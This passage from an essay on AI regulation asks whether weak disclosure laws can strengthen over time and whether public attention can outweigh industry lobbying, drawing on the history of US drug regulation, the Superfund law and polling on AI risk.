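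A weak disclosure law can still do harm if people mistake a published plan for proof of safety. None of the evidence so far measures how often that happens with AI. An inexpensive first step would be to survey customers or legislators about what they think a published safety plan guarantees.

McCarty argues that in some complex industries, rules that favour the companies may be the best the public can get, because a ban or no regulation would be worse. Moss and Carpenter add that this isn't always true, and give American drug regulation as an exception.

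### Can a weak law become stronger later?

US drug law became stricter gradually. In 1906 Congress let the federal government inspect drugs already on sale and remove them. It added review before sale in the 1930s, and in 1962 it also required companies to prove that their drugs worked. Carpenter and Ezell attribute these changes to scientific advances combined with particular crises. They also report that European drug regulators, which used to be laxer than the FDA, moved towards the American approach, although people often expect competition between countries to weaken rules.

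The first and last of these laws were 56 years apart, and many people died in some of the crises along the way. AI law has moved faster, as the Illinois audit requirement and California's November recommendations show. But Congress could stop this progress by overriding state laws with weaker federal ones. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that gradual improvement may not work for the most severe risks, because a society might not recover from the disaster that revealed the need for better rules.

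Ball would see the growth of these laws as the problem. He worries about what a modest law today may become, because he thinks regulation "spins out of control" as it interacts with politics. A reader of *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* replied that minimal rules now might prevent worse ones later, because if a scandal broke and no agency existed, politicians would panic and write a new law that would probably be broader. The history of drug regulation doesn't settle this dispute, because people who agree that drug law grew stronger after crises still disagree about whether it grew too strong.

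### Can public attention outweigh lobbying?

Stigler's theory suggests that capture can rarely be avoided, because each member of the public has too little at stake to organise. Moss and Carpenter describe several cases in which it was avoided. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which deals with toxic waste sites, over strong objections from the chemical industry. National news coverage of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a chemical dump, had alarmed the public. Another study found that members of Congress in the early twentieth century were more likely to depart from their usual voting pattern on an issue after a magazine had exposed wrongdoing. Mine safety inspectors have also been more aggressive after widely reported accidents.

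These examples show that the public can win, but not how often it does, since historians are more likely to study a surprising victory than an ordinary defeat. *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* describes capture as a natural result of too little public involvement in making policy. If that is right, AI safety has an advantage over most technical subjects, because people already worry about it. R Street cites a Pew poll in which 57% of Americans rated the risks of AI to society as high, while only 25% rated the benefits as high.

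But worry doesn't always lead to useful rules. Tabarrok recalls that at a Senate hearing in May 2023, Richard Blumenthal quoted a warning from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that superhuman AI threatens humanity's existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman may have meant the effect on jobs. Voters alarmed about AI may likewise want action on jobs, electricity bills or copyright, and a politician can satisfy them without making safety plans stricter.

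Public attention also tends to follow visible events, such as the Hugging Face attack. Few voters would have heard about the late amendments that removed SB 53's audit requirement. Public pressure is therefore more likely to produce a new law after an accident than to stop officials from accepting weak plans in the years between accidents.
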